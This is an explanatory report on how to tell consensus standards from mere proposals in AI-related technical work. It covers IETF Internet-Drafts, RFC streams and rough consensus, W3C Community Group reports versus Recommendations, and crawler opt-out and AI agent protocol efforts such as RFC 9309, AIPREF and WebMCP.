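# Consensus standards and proposals in AI governance: how to tell them apart

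## What counts as a standard, and who writes standards for AI

A technical standard is a document of agreed rules that lets products from different makers work together, or lets a buyer or inspector check them against the same criteria. Standards specify things like the thread of a screw, the format of a web request, or the steps of a quality audit. In artificial intelligence, they cover vocabulary, risk management and, more recently, how AI systems fetch web pages and call outside software. Several bodies with quite different procedures write such documents, as do companies and private individuals, and the results can look much alike on the page.

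For example, two documents cover how automated visitors, including the crawlers that collect text for AI models, should treat a website. Both are in the public database of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops most of the internet's basic protocols. Both have an IETF identifier and use the capitalised "MUST" that engineers reserve for strict requirements.

RFC 9309, *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), contains the rules for robots.txt, a text file in which a site owner lists the pages that crawlers should leave alone. According to the status note on its first page, the text has had public review, it represents "the consensus of the IETF community", and the IETF's steering group has approved it.

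The other document is draft-srijal-agents-policy-00, *AGENTS.TXT* (Dutta, 2025), which an independent author posted in October 2025. It proposes a file similar to robots.txt but stricter. The first line of the file holds a hash, a kind of checksum, of the rules below it, and a program that finds the hash missing or wrong must treat the whole site as closed. The draft's heading reads "Intended status: Standards Track", but that is only what the author hopes for. The database shows no IETF stream and no responsible official. The reference list gives the wrong author and title for RFC 9309. The hash in the sample file is the one that an empty file would produce, so a program that obeyed the draft would treat the sample site as closed, though a comment in the sample warns that the hash may not be accurate. The draft expired in April 2026 and no revision followed.

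RFC 9309 also started as an individual's draft, so starting that way doesn't count against a document. The two documents differ in what other people did with them afterward.

### Specification, standard, proposal

A *specification* is a document that states technical requirements precisely enough for someone to follow or check them, whoever wrote it. Koster's text and Dutta's are both specifications.

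A *standard* has to meet further conditions, and definitions differ on which. The Croatian standards body HZN, in its entry *Standard*, uses the wording common among national bodies, which requires a document to be established by consensus and approved by a recognised body. Article 2 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated or continuous application, and with which compliance is not compulsory. This definition does not include the word "consensus", though the regulation uses it elsewhere. Under the same article, only standards adopted by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) count as international. The IETF is not on that list, and it is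 not a European or national body as the regulation defines them. RFC 9309 is therefore not a "standard" in EU law, although engineers commonly call it one.

A *consensus standard* is a specification that a recognised body has approved under published rules that let affected parties take part, object and appeal. RFC 9309 and ISO standards both qualify, regardless of how legislatures treat them.

A *proposal* is a specification that no standards body has yet agreed to, whatever its title or official label. The IETF calls the entry level of its standards track "Proposed Standard", so RFC 9309 is a Proposed Standard but not a proposal in this sense. Dutta's draft has "Standards Track" in its heading but is only a proposal. It would not count as a "draft standard" in EU law either, because that term means a text that a standards body is considering for adoption and has circulated for comment.

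Finally, a *de facto standard* is a specification in wide use, whether or not any body agreed to it. Robots.txt was one for most of its history. Martijn Koster devised it in 1994 after crawlers overwhelmed Koster's site, and search engines adopted it. Illyes writes in *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol* that it was a de facto standard for more than 20 years. Illyes works at Google, which runs one of the largest crawlers, and co-wrote the RFC, but nobody seriously disputes this account.

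### Consensus without unanimity

The usual definition of consensus comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary that ISO/IEC (2004) published and ISO reconfirmed in February 2026. It defines consensus as "general agreement" in which no important part of the interests concerned sustains opposition on a substantial issue, reached through a process that tries to take every party's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. A note adds that consensus "need not imply unanimity."

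Consensus does not require unanimity because many committee members work for competing firms, and a unanimity rule would give each of them a veto, including the firm whose existing product does things another way. The *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1* (ISO/IEC, 2026), which set out the procedural rules, explicitly rule out a veto. An objection counts as sustained opposition only if an important part of the concerned interest voices it in minuted meetings and maintains it, and if it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee wants. The committee's leadership records any objection that falls short of this and moves on. It must try in good faith to resolve an objection that qualifies, though it need not succeed, and the objector can then appeal.

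The committee's leadership decides, case by case, which interests are "concerned" and whether consensus exists. If there is doubt about consensus on a revised committee draft, the chair may rely on a two-thirds majority of the participating members who vote. A claim that a document has consensus therefore rests partly on the chair's judgement, which can be appealed. The IETF similarly trusts its working group chairs to judge *rough consensus*, in which participants raise objections and the group answers them without counting votes.

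### Three kinds of source

Biddle (2017), in *No Standard for Standards*, set out a framework for the "bewildering variety" of ways in which technology standards come about. Biddle's *Linux Foundation is Eating the World* summarises it as three kinds of source. *Formal standards organisations*, such as ISO and ITU, have some direct or indirect government authority to create standards. *Consortia*, such as the groups behind USB and Bluetooth, are collaborations led by the private sector without that authority. The third source is a *single company* that writes a specification and promotes it to the industry.

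Government authority is a poor guide to which standards end up in products. Biddle and co-authors found 251 standards in a laptop from around 2010, of which 44% came from consortia, 36% from formal organisations and 20% from single companies. Those figures are old and describe hardware, but nothing about AI suggests that formal bodies would do better there. Formal bodies are slower, and Biddle thinks they work best once the market has settled on an answer.

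In *From TCP/IP to MCP*, Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond (2026) apply Biddle's categories to protocols for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. They class the IETF as a consortium. Their example of a single company's specification is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting AI systems to outside tools, as the AI developer Anthropic released it in November 2024. Thirteen months later Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Bucknall and colleagues also class as a consortium, so the change of steward moved MCP from one category to another.

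The scheme helps identify who stands behind a document, but it is much less useful for finding out who had a say in it or how much agreement it has. "Consortium", for example, covers both the IETF and the Agentic AI Foundation. The IETF has no members, and people join its working groups as individuals, for free. Companies pay to join the Agentic AI Foundation, and its eight top-tier members each appoint a representative to its governing board. Biddle concedes that the boundaries between categories are blurry, with some large consortia looking much like formal bodies.

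### Four bodies that write standards for AI

Four bodies matter most here. They differ first of all in who may take part.

The IETF is open to any individual, and governments have no formal role. Participants are supposed to speak for themselves, not for their employers. Critics point out that technology companies pay staff to take part full-time, and Bucknall and colleagues cite a finding that the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of RFC drafts from 2010 to 2019. Two IETF groups deal directly with AI. *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) describes AI Preferences, which is working out how publishers can state whether AI systems may use their content for training, and Web Bot Auth, which is designing a cryptographic way for automated visitors to prove their identity.

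The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) maintains web standards. Its members are organisations, mostly companies, universities and public bodies. It also hosts Community Groups, which anyone may join, but their reports are not W3C standards. Its AI work includes an interface for running neural networks in a browser, and several Community Groups discuss protocols for AI agents.

ISO and IEC develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, JTC 1/SC 42, in which countries take part through national bodies. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, writes that national delegations have equal votes and considers SC 42 the most active and best-established forum for international AI standards. By 2024 SC 42 had published documents on terminology, the robustness of neural networks and risk management.

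CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, have a joint AI committee, JTC 21, which is writing the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. The EU distinguishes these two organisations, which work through national representation, from the telecommunications body ETSI, in which stakeholders take part directly. When the European Commission requests a standard, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept the request and whether to adopt the result.

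Flanagan also names the engineers' association IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and the ITU, and says that new groups seem to appear almost weekly.

### Four questions

Asking whether a document "is a standard" combines four separate questions, and their answers can differ.

1. Who published it? The RFC series includes RFC 1149, titled "A Standard for the Transmission of IP Datagrams on Avian Carriers". It is an April Fools' joke about carrier pigeons.
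2. Who agreed to it? ISO and the ITU's predecessor agreed on the Open Systems Interconnection protocols, with the backing of the European Community and of IBM, and the internet's own TCP/IP protocols beat them anyway. By the early 1990s many of the ISO committees were running their work over TCP/IP email.
3. Who uses it? MCP connects AI systems to more than 170,000 tools, and OpenAI and Google back it, yet no formal standards organisation has approved it.
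4. What legal force does it have? The same national bodies can adopt two European standards by the same procedure, and only the one whose reference the Commission publishes in the EU's Official Journal becomes a route to showing compliance with the law.

A standard can gain use, agreement and legal force at different times and in no fixed order. Websites used robots.txt for decades before it became a consensus standard, RFC 9309, in 2022. Biddle thinks this is common, since technologies that reach formal bodies have frequently won over the market already. Legal force tends to come last. Fort notes that standards are mostly voluntary but can become binding once policymakers refer to them in regulation. RFC 9309 states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". Ignoring a robots.txt file breaks a consensus standard, but whether it also breaks a law depends on the country and on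 what else the site owner has done.

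## Internet-Drafts, RFCs and IETF standards

The IETF does almost all of its work in public and keeps the drafts, mailing-list messages and dates, so anyone can check how far a document got. *The Internet Standards Process* (Bradner, 1996), known as RFC 2026, sets out the basic rules. Later RFCs have amended it but not replaced it.

RFC 8441 is a convenient example of the procedure because Huitema (2021), in *Evaluation of a Sample of RFCs Produced in 2018*, reconstructed its dates from the datatracker, the IETF's public database. Its eight pages specify how to run WebSockets, which keep a two-way connection open between a web page and a server, over version 2 of HTTP, the web's transfer protocol. It took eleven months, much less than usual, but passed through all the normal steps.

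| Date | Step | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2017 | First individual draft | The author |
| 19 December 2017 | Adoption by a working group | The group; its chairs judge consensus |
| Before May 2018 | Working group last call | The group; its chairs judge consensus |
| 7 May 2018 | IETF-wide last call opens | The steering group (IESG) |
| 18 June 2018 | Approval as a Proposed Standard | The IESG |
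| 18 September 2018 | Publication as RFC 8441 | The RFC Editor |

The IETF sorts its working groups into areas, each with its own directors. The area directors and the IETF chair make up the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves standards. The RFC Editor edits and publishes the RFC series.

### Posting a draft, and its expiry

An author posts an Internet-Draft by uploading a file in the right format. Nobody reviews the content before it is posted, even now that authors use AI tools to write drafts. The author chooses the file name, which is normally "draft-" followed by the author's surname and a topic.

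Under RFC 2026, a draft that goes unchanged for more than six months drops out of the directory unless the IESG has recommended it for publication. Posting a new version restarts the six-month period. *Some Anachronisms and Gaps in IETF Standards Process Documents* (Carpenter, 2026) calls this expiry "illusory" because the IETF archives every draft permanently and the datatracker only marks old ones as inactive. Some authors post a new version every six months, with no significant change, to keep a draft current. The oldest current draft listed in *Making an RFC in Today's IETF* (Huston, 2024) was 22 years and 8 months old in February 2024 and had reached revision 38.

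An Internet-Draft's age and number of revisions are not evidence of support. Warren Kumari, then an IETF area director, wrote a deliberately nonsensical draft, took it to revision 13 and remarked in it that "drivel which endures remains drivel". *The IETF is not the ‘standards police’* (2021), a post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, describes the draft.

### Adoption by a working group

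An author who wants the IETF to take up a draft brings it to a working group. The chairs ask on the mailing list whether the group should adopt it, and judge from the replies whether the group agrees. If it does, the draft gets a new file name that begins with "draft-ietf-" and the group's name, and its version number restarts at 00. The author often stays on as editor, but the group now decides what goes into the text.

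The revision of RFC 2026 itself went through this change. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2025) began as an individual draft, draft-rsalz-2026bis, and became draft-ietf-procon-2026bis when it was adopted by the PROCON working group, which is consolidating the IETF's process documents. The datatracker now labels the old file "Expired & archived", but this doesn't mean the proposal failed, since a "Replaced by" line on the same page links to the live version.

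Adoption is a weaker commitment than the new name suggests. PROCON is also revising the rules for working groups, and the IETF (2026) minutes of its July meeting record a discussion of what adoption means. David Schinazi, an editor of that revision, had added text saying that adoption simply makes a draft the basis for future work. Colin Perkins, a longtime participant, asked the editors to add that adoption does not commit a group to publishing anything, and that a group may "unadopt" a draft. A "draft-ietf-" name is therefore good evidence that a working group is working on the subject from that text, but poor evidence that the group agrees with any particular sentence in it.

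### Last calls and approval

When the chairs think a draft is finished, they announce a *working group last call*, a final period for the group's objections. A draft can need several. The PROCON working group held a last call on version 08 of the revised RFC 2026 (Bernstein, 2026), and by July it had version 11 in another, according to the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)* page.

If the chairs find consensus, the draft goes to the group's area director, and the IESG then announces an *IETF-wide last call*. Anyone may comment, including people outside the group. The period lasts at least two weeks, or at least four if the draft did not come from a working group. The IESG then decides whether the document's technical quality and clarity are good enough. It may choose a different category from the one the group requested.

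Last calls can change documents. RFC 8429, which deprecates two obsolete encryption algorithms, returned to its working group after its first IETF-wide last call and then went through a second one. Huitema attributes most of the 280 days that followed to a question about an older RFC's status that, for a while, nobody was actively trying to resolve.

After approval, a draft goes through copy-editing and a final check by its authors. The IETF calls this check "AUTH48" because it nominally takes 48 hours, but it took 33 days for RFC 8441.

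RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, was never a working group document. Under RFC 2026, an individual can also bring a draft directly to the IESG, and in current practice an area director has to sponsor it. Koster's robots.txt draft took this route and kept its individual file name until it became an RFC. A file name without "draft-ietf-" shows that no working group has adopted the draft, but a few such drafts still become standards.

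### Proposed Standard and Internet Standard

An approved specification normally starts as a Proposed Standard. Under RFC 2026, it is generally stable and has had significant community review, but it usually does not need a working implementation. RFC 2026 advised implementers to treat Proposed Standards as immature and to keep them out of systems where a disruption would matter.

Hardly anyone follows that advice now. The encryption protocol TLS 1.3 was published as a Proposed Standard in 2018, and Huitema counted 21 implementations and found it in the major browsers. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft replacement for the rules, describes Proposed Standards as good enough to deploy on the internet.

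The second level, Internet Standard, requires significant implementation, successful operational experience and a further decision by the IESG. A specification that reaches this level also gets a number in the separate "STD" series. The IETF abolished an intermediate level, confusingly named "Draft Standard", with RFC 6410 in 2011. Carpenter argues that the two remaining levels should merge too, because the IESG already reviews Proposed Standards about as strictly as Internet Standards, and repeats an old saying that "The Internet runs on Proposed Standards." The word "Proposed" on RFC 9309 is therefore not a reason to discount it.

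### Rough consensus

The fullest account of how a working group reaches rough consensus is Pete Resnick's RFC 7282, *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014).

Resnick advises chairs to ask who cannot live with option A, and why, instead of asking who prefers it. The group must then address each objection but need not accommodate it. Suppose an engineer objects that a design will slow down small devices. The group may change the design, or it may examine the problem and conclude, with reasons, that the slowdown is acceptable. Either response addresses the objection. If the group has also addressed all the other objections, there is rough consensus, even if the engineer still disagrees. If it has ignored the engineer's point, there is no rough consensus, however few people share that view.

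Resnick illustrates rough consensus with two extreme examples. A hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of it if the five have found a real flaw that the hundred have not answered. Five in favour and a hundred against may be enough if the hundred have raised nothing that the group has not already dealt with. Accepting the second case as rough consensus protects the IETF, which has no membership list, from a company that sends a crowd. At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for the option they favour, which gives a rough idea of opinion without a headcount. Resnick thinks chairs should use a hum to start a discussion, never to settle one.

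The method depends heavily on the chair, who has to recognise when an objection has been answered well enough, and percentages don't help with that. The 1998 working group rules include a rule of thumb that 51% support is too little for rough consensus and 99% is more than enough. At the July meeting PROCON agreed to drop this rule of thumb from the revision. Perkins pointed out that even a 99% majority cannot override a valid technical objection that remains unresolved, and others complained that "rules lawyers" kept exploiting the numbers.

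Resnick's RFC is informational and changes no rules. Carpenter found no current document that clearly makes the IESG the judge of consensus across the whole IETF or formally establishes that unanimity is unnecessary. Both points are commonly accepted, and PROCON has agreed to include the IESG's role in its revision.

### Appeals

Anyone may dispute a working group's decision, even someone who has never taken part in the group. RFC 2026 allows disputes on the grounds that the group did not adequately consider the person's views or that it made a technical mistake serious enough to endanger the result. The objector first talks to the chairs, and can then appeal to the area director, then the full IESG, and then the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), a separate committee whose decision is final. Appeals must start within two months of the decision becoming public.

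Complaints about the IESG's conduct go first to the IESG and then to the IAB. The IAB can annul an IESG decision but cannot replace it with its own. Someone who thinks the rules themselves are unfair can appeal to the trustees of the Internet Society, the IETF's parent organisation.

People do use the appeals procedure. The IETF leadership's report for July 2026 lists five appeals since the March meeting. In one, the complaint was that the chairs of the TLS group had falsely claimed consensus to publish a draft on a new signature scheme.

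### RFCs that are not standards

RFC 1796, which Huitema, Postel and Crocker published in 1995, has the title *Not All RFCs are Standards*, and readers have needed the reminder ever since. One reason is that documents reach the RFC series through separate publication *streams*. McQuistin, Karan and colleagues (2021), in *Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment*, describe four:

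- the IETF stream, which carries all the standards;
- the stream of the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a sister organisation for longer-term research;
- the IAB's stream;
- the Independent stream, whose editor can publish documents from outside all of these bodies.

A fifth, for documents about the RFC series itself, has since joined them.

Huitema's study is itself an Independent-stream RFC, number 8963. According to the note on its first page, the RFC Editor "makes no statement about its value for implementation or deployment", and such documents are not candidates for any level of standard. RFC 8479, in Huitema's sample, has an RFC number like any other, but it records how one software library, GnuTLS, stores certain encryption keys. The IESG asked the Independent editor to hold it until working groups had a chance to take it up. None wanted it, so it came out on the Independent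 stream. Its author knows of no other software that relies on it.

The other reason is that each RFC has a category. Besides the standards track, there are *Experimental* documents, which typically come from research or development, and *Informational* ones, which RFC 2026 describes as general information. Neither kind is a standard "in any sense". The 1990 carrier-pigeon RFC is Experimental. *Historic* covers obsolete specifications, and *Best Current Practice* covers operating advice and the IETF's own procedures, including RFC 2026. Best Current Practice documents go through nearly the same approval as a standard.

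Until 2020 the IESG could publish an Informational or Experimental RFC on the IETF stream without IETF-wide consensus. Since Halpern and Rescorla's RFC 8789, every IETF-stream RFC has needed rough consensus. This fits poorly with RFC 2026, under which an Informational document "does not represent an Internet community consensus or recommendation". Salz and Bradner leave that phrase out of their revision of RFC 2026. When the IETF reaches consensus on an Informational document, it agrees to publish the text as information, which is much less than recommending that people implement it.

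Even informed writers blur these distinctions. The APNIC post warns against over-reading drafts, yet it says that a draft which becomes an RFC reflects rough consensus. That is wrong for RFCs outside the IETF stream and for some IETF-stream RFCs from before 2020, so readers have to check an RFC's stream, category and date.

### Citing drafts, and the revision of RFC 2026

In a boxed warning in RFC 2026, Bradner wrote that no paper, report or request for proposals should refer to an Internet-Draft, "nor should a vendor claim compliance with an Internet-Draft." An author could at most mention a forthcoming standards-track specification as "Work in Progress", without citing the draft.

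Carpenter shows that IETF participants routinely break the rule on citation. Drafts cite other drafts, published RFCs cite drafts, and some official registries of protocol values use drafts as stable references. Carpenter defends the practice because readers could not easily find the cited documents otherwise. Carpenter's paper, itself an individual draft, cites five others with links.

Citing drafts in RFCs causes fewer problems than it might. If one draft depends on another, so that nobody could implement the first without the second, the two are normally held until they can be published as RFCs together. The drafts that published RFCs cite are therefore mostly background reading. A regulator or purchasing department that requires compliance with a draft has no such safeguard, and the draft's author may later change or abandon it.

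Salz and Bradner's draft would bring the rule closer to practice. Version 10, from June 2026, allows authors to cite a draft directly as "Work in Progress" if they can reasonably expect it to become an RFC. Carpenter considers this a change to the rule, which goes beyond PROCON's job of clarifying the old text. The section on Internet-Drafts also omits Bradner's box, including the ban on claiming compliance. It keeps the point that drafts have no formal status and adds that they "may sink from sight".

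The revision of RFC 2026 is still a draft. At the July meeting, the editors agreed to reverse one earlier change and make several more, and the group sought to amend its charter to cover the work. In September, Carpenter still cited version 11, from 1 July, as the latest. The draft had not yet gone through IETF-wide last call or IESG review, so RFC 2026 and its amendments remain in force.

### How many drafts become RFCs, and how long it takes

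Most drafts never become RFCs. Huston counted 39,719 drafts and 8,225 RFCs since June 1989, a rate of about 21%. In February 2024 there were 2,185 current drafts. The 21% is only a rough guide to a given proposal's chances. If the count goes by file name, a draft that a working group adopts and renames is counted twice, which understates the rate. A draft that no group has adopted probably has a much lower chance than 21%.

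Preliminary findings that Marcelo Santos was due to present to a research group in July 2026 support that guess. According to the abstract in the IRTF's *Agenda IETF126* (2026), a draft's fate depends largely on whether a working group adopts it, and some apparent differences between regions and subject areas change once the analysis accounts for adoption. The abstract gives no survival rates.

Most Internet-Draft submissions are new versions of existing drafts. Huston counts about 350 submissions in an ordinary month, of which only 50 to 80 are first versions. McQuistin and colleagues report 7,547 submissions and 309 RFCs for 2020, but because of these repeat submissions, the 4% ratio is not the share of drafts that become RFCs.

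For drafts that become RFCs, the time from first draft to publication rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020, according to McQuistin and colleagues. Huitema's average for 2018 is close to the 2020 figure, at three years and four months. Two years and ten months of that came before the IETF-wide last call, so most of the delay lies in the working groups. Huitema warns that his sample, 20 of the year's 209 documents, is too small for general statistics. Huston estimates six to eight years, about twice as long. About three years is the better figure, because the other two sources agree and used dates from the datatracker.

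### Crawler rules at three stages

Three sets of IETF documents now deal with what automated visitors may do with a website, and each is at a different stage.

RFC 9309 is a finished IETF-stream Proposed Standard, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI cites it. But the RFC provides no way for site owners to state what a crawler's operator may do with a page after fetching it. Site owners work around this by setting separate rules for each crawler. OpenAI, for example, uses GPTBot to collect training data and OAI-SearchBot for search, so a site can block one and admit the other. This doesn't work when a company uses one crawler for both purposes.

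The IETF set up the AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) in early 2025 to deal with that gap. Its two main drafts are draft-ietf-aipref-vocab, which defines the kinds of use about which a publisher can state a preference, and draft-ietf-aipref-attach, which covers how to attach the preference to a page, through robots.txt or the headers a server sends with it. *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026), a Japanese explainer from AI観測ラボ, describes three uses under discussion at the end of October: training AI models, supplying material for AI answers, and search. The drafts were still unfinished, and a stated preference would not physically stop anyone from using the content.

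The working group has adopted these drafts, but they have not passed any later step. Opinion outside the group is also divided over how far the IETF should go. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) objects to IETF work that could restrict crawling and scraping, arguing that people depend on both to find, preserve and analyse public information. If someone raised an objection like this in the working group, Resnick's test would require the group to answer it, even if most participants disagreed.

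The third document, Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, is an individual draft first posted on 30 October 2026. Under Kelley's method, a site owner would write ordinary robots.txt rules but put a purpose, such as AI training, in the line that normally holds a crawler's name. This needs no new commands or grammar, whereas one of the working group's methods adds a new line to the file.

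Kelley's file name is draft-kelley-aipref-training-preference-signal. Kelley chose to include "aipref" in the name, and it does not mean that the group has adopted the draft. The datatracker page lists no stream or intended status and carries a notice that the draft is "not endorsed by the IETF" and has "no formal standing" in its standards process.

Yet this document has the most commercial support. The week Kelley posted it, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all announced plans to support the mechanism. Cooper (2026), who chaired the IETF from 2017 to 2021, notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that Kelley works at Anthropic. Cooper also complains that the announcements and much of the coverage left out how the product changes relate to the standards work, which was still going on.

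Companies often implement drafts early, and RFC 2026 lists "prior implementation and testing" among the goals of the IETF process. The support for Kelley's mechanism makes wide use likely, and AIPREF may yet adopt it or borrow from it. But so far only an employee of one AI developer and the companies that would receive the signals have agreed to it. Publishers can take part in AIPREF, and its chairs would have to make sure that the group dealt with publishers' objections before a last call could succeed.

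### Work on AI agents after IETF 127

Agent standards are at an earlier stage. At the IETF meeting in Montreal in November 2025, two participants held a side meeting on how AI agents should communicate with each other and with tools. It drew 125 people in the room and about as many online, but side meetings have no formal standing. The IETF's January 2026 blog post *Agentic AI communications* links to a "strawman" charter, a rough text for people to criticise. The organisers planned to write a proper charter over the following months.

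By IETF 127, held in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November 2026, some of the work had reached established groups. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports on the OAuth and WIMSE groups and their joint session there. The OAuth group maintains the protocol that lets one application act for a user on another without the user's password. The WIMSE group works on how pieces of software prove their identity to each other across different systems, and has adopted a draft on the identity of AI agents. Part of the joint session concerned an ambiguity in OAuth, where an identifier may refer to a program or to one running copy of it. This matters because an agent can start other agents to do parts of a task, and a service may need to know which one it is dealing with.

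AUDIT (Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability) was a "Birds of a Feather" session, an exploratory meeting that area directors use to gauge support before they propose a working group. Carpenter notes that the IESG holds some of these sessions with no intention of forming a group, and that a topic sometimes gets more than one. A session cannot adopt a draft, so a specification presented at AUDIT has the same standing as any other individual draft. The WIMSE draft on agent identity is one step further along, but it must still go through working group last call, IETF-wide last call and IESG review.

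## W3C Community Group reports and W3C Recommendations

The IETF keeps drafts and standards in one database, but W3C separates them by group. Both *Community Groups* and *Working Groups* write specifications, but only a Working Group, whose charter W3C's members have reviewed, can produce a *W3C Recommendation*, W3C's name for a finished standard. Both kinds of group use W3C's name and website, and some Community Groups have almost the same name as a Working Group.

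### How a Community Group starts

Anyone with a W3C account can propose a Community Group. According to W3C's May 2025 notice *Proposed Group*, W3C launches the group once it has five supporters. The proposer can be one of the five.

Taking part in a W3C Community Group is free, and by default W3C staff are not involved. Unlike Internet-Drafts, the groups have no end date. Under W3C's *Community and Business Group Process*, a group's proposer may write its first working rules, and the chair then decides how the group changes them. The rules must be public and fair to every participant. W3C encourages groups to seek consensus but does not require it, so "the group agreed" can mean different things in different groups.

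W3C deliberately made Community Groups easy to start. According to Creative Bloq's *W3C launches Community Groups*, Harry Halpin of W3C said that developers could "start to build mindshare" within minutes. W3C's *Community Groups* listed 188 open groups on 26 August 2026, many of them about AI agents.

A Community Group can publish specifications, use cases and white papers, first as drafts and then as final reports. W3C copies final reports to its main website, at addresses containing "CG-FINAL". "Final" means only that the group has finished the report; W3C has not approved it.

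W3C states on its list of groups that "Community Groups do not create W3C standards", and adds in its launch announcements that hosting a group does not imply endorsement. It advises anyone who wants a W3C standard to choose a Working Group. It also notes that Community Group technologies that gain traction often move to a Working Group, so a Community Group report may be an early version of a standard.

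### The standards track

The rules for Recommendations are in the W3C Process Document, whose current edition took effect on 18 August 2025 (W3C, 2025). This edition removed a late stage called Proposed Recommendation, so older guides describe a step that no longer exists. *Process 2025*, a W3C staff presentation (Daoust, 2025), explains who decides at each remaining step.

| Step | What it involves | Who decides |
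|---|---|---|
| Charter | Sets the Working Group's scope and planned documents | W3C, after review by its members |
| First Public Working Draft | Opens the text to public comment | The group, with staff approval |
| Further Working Drafts | Revise the text | The group |
| Candidate Recommendation Snapshot | Presents a reviewed design for implementers to test | The group, with staff approval |
| Recommendation | Becomes a W3C standard | The group, with staff approval and a review by members |

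Before a specification can become a Candidate Recommendation, the group must seek *wide review*, including comments from W3C's specialists in accessibility, internationalisation, privacy and security, and from its Technical Architecture Group (TAG), a small committee that looks after the overall design of the web. The group must also show that implementations exist and work together. The Advisory Committee, in which each member organisation has one representative, carries out the final review.

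Someone who disagrees with a W3C decision can file a formal objection, and a W3C Council that rules on the dispute has to explain its decision in writing (Robertson, 2026, *A W3C council must give reasons*). With these safeguards, a W3C Recommendation qualifies as a consensus standard. The steering group of the WHATWG, the separate body that maintains HTML, has to decide disputes but does not have to explain its decisions.

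Even a Recommendation can include text that has not completed the approval process. W3C's *Geolocation* (2025), the standard that lets a website request a device's location, carries a notice that it "contains proposed substantive changes". The Working Group, W3C staff and W3C members must still approve those changes. A contract or regulation that cites a Recommendation should give its date and exclude any proposed changes.

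### Patent commitments

A company with a patent on something a specification requires could charge or sue anyone who implements the specification. W3C handles this risk differently for Community Groups and Working Groups.

Participants in a Working Group agree to license such patents free of charge to anyone who implements the Recommendation. The license covers the whole specification, including the parts others wrote. A participant can exclude a particular patent only during set periods, which in Daoust's diagram come after the First Public Working Draft and after a Candidate Recommendation Snapshot. Companies therefore have to check their patents while the group can still design around them.

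In a Community Group, participants sign a Contributor License Agreement, whose patent commitment covers only their own contributions. Community Group drafts carry a notice that there is "a limited opt-out". When a report is final, W3C invites participants to sign a voluntary second agreement, the Final Specification Agreement, which extends the commitment to the whole report. An implementer's patent protection therefore depends on who contributed and who signed, and a company that only watched the discussion may have made no patent commitment.

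### Group Notes and Member Submissions

W3C also publishes documents that come from chartered groups or paying members but are not standards.

A *Group Note* is a document that a chartered group publishes for reference. *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026) describes the duties that browsers and similar software owe to their users. The TAG published it as a Group Note on 22 October 2026, in the same part of W3C's site as the Recommendations. According to its status section, Group Notes "are not endorsed by W3C" or its members, and W3C's patent policy attaches no licensing commitments to the document. A Note therefore gives implementers less patent protection than a Community Group draft.

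Some chartered groups cannot write standards. The Web & AI Interest Group studies how AI affects the web, and its charter rules out Recommendation-track documents (W3C, 2025). A policymaker looking for W3C's position on AI agents may well find one of this group's reports, which can inform a policy but cannot serve as a technical requirement.

A *Member Submission* is a document that one or more W3C members send in for discussion. W3C publishes it with a staff comment and a standard notice that W3C does not endorse the content and has not committed any resources to the subject. A company that pays for membership can get its specification onto W3C's website this way, but it still needs a Working Group to turn the text into a standard.

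### Three groups working on AI agents

The AI Agent Protocol Community Group wants AI agents from different makers to find each other and work together. Gaowei Chang proposed it on 8 May 2025 with four other supporters, according to W3C's *AI Agent Protocol Community Group*. On 19 August 2025 an automatic email from W3C announced the group's first draft specification, titled "Protocol". The group also lists a use-case document and a white paper, but no final report and no transfer to a Working Group. Part of the work has gone to another Community Group, Agent Trust Protocol, whose founders the chairs invited to write the security and privacy modules. The original group had marked those modules as awaiting contributions. Anyone who implements the full design would therefore depend on two Community Groups, which do not write W3C standards.

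The Agent-to-Web Framework group is at an earlier stage. Wolfgang Wimmer proposed it on 22 March 2026, again with four other supporters, to develop a way for website owners to state what agents may do on their sites, such as place orders or book appointments. Robots.txt and the IETF's AI Preferences work do not cover such actions. The group shares its name with the framework it started from, but W3C's *Agent-to-Web Framework (A2WF) Community Group* (2026) calls that framework a non-binding starting point and lists no draft or final reports. A claim that a product follows "W3C's Agent-to-Web Framework" would refer to a text that W3C has not approved and the group has not published.

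The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group, which develops shared vocabularies for AI systems, labels its work more clearly than most. It states above its list of documents that they are drafts unless otherwise noted and that they "are not W3C Standards and are not on the W3C Standards Track." The list includes a "WebMCP" heading, but that specification belongs to a different group.

### WebMCP, a draft that browsers already run

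WebMCP lets a web page give an AI agent a list of actions to call directly. An airline's page could offer a flight-search tool, for example, so the agent doesn't have to work out which boxes to fill in. WebMCP borrows the idea of a tool from the Model Context Protocol but is not part of that protocol.

Anssi Kostiainen of Intel proposed on 19 August 2025 that the Web Machine Learning Community Group take on WebMCP, and the group's new charter took effect in September. W3C also has a Web Machine Learning *Working* Group, with the same chair and many of the same participants, and the two hold joint meetings. The names are easy to confuse. In a February update meant partly to correct an earlier post, Brosset (2026) wrote that Microsoft and Google were developing WebMCP through the Working Group. However, the *WebMCP* draft belongs to the Community Group and, according to its notice, is not on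 the Standards Track.

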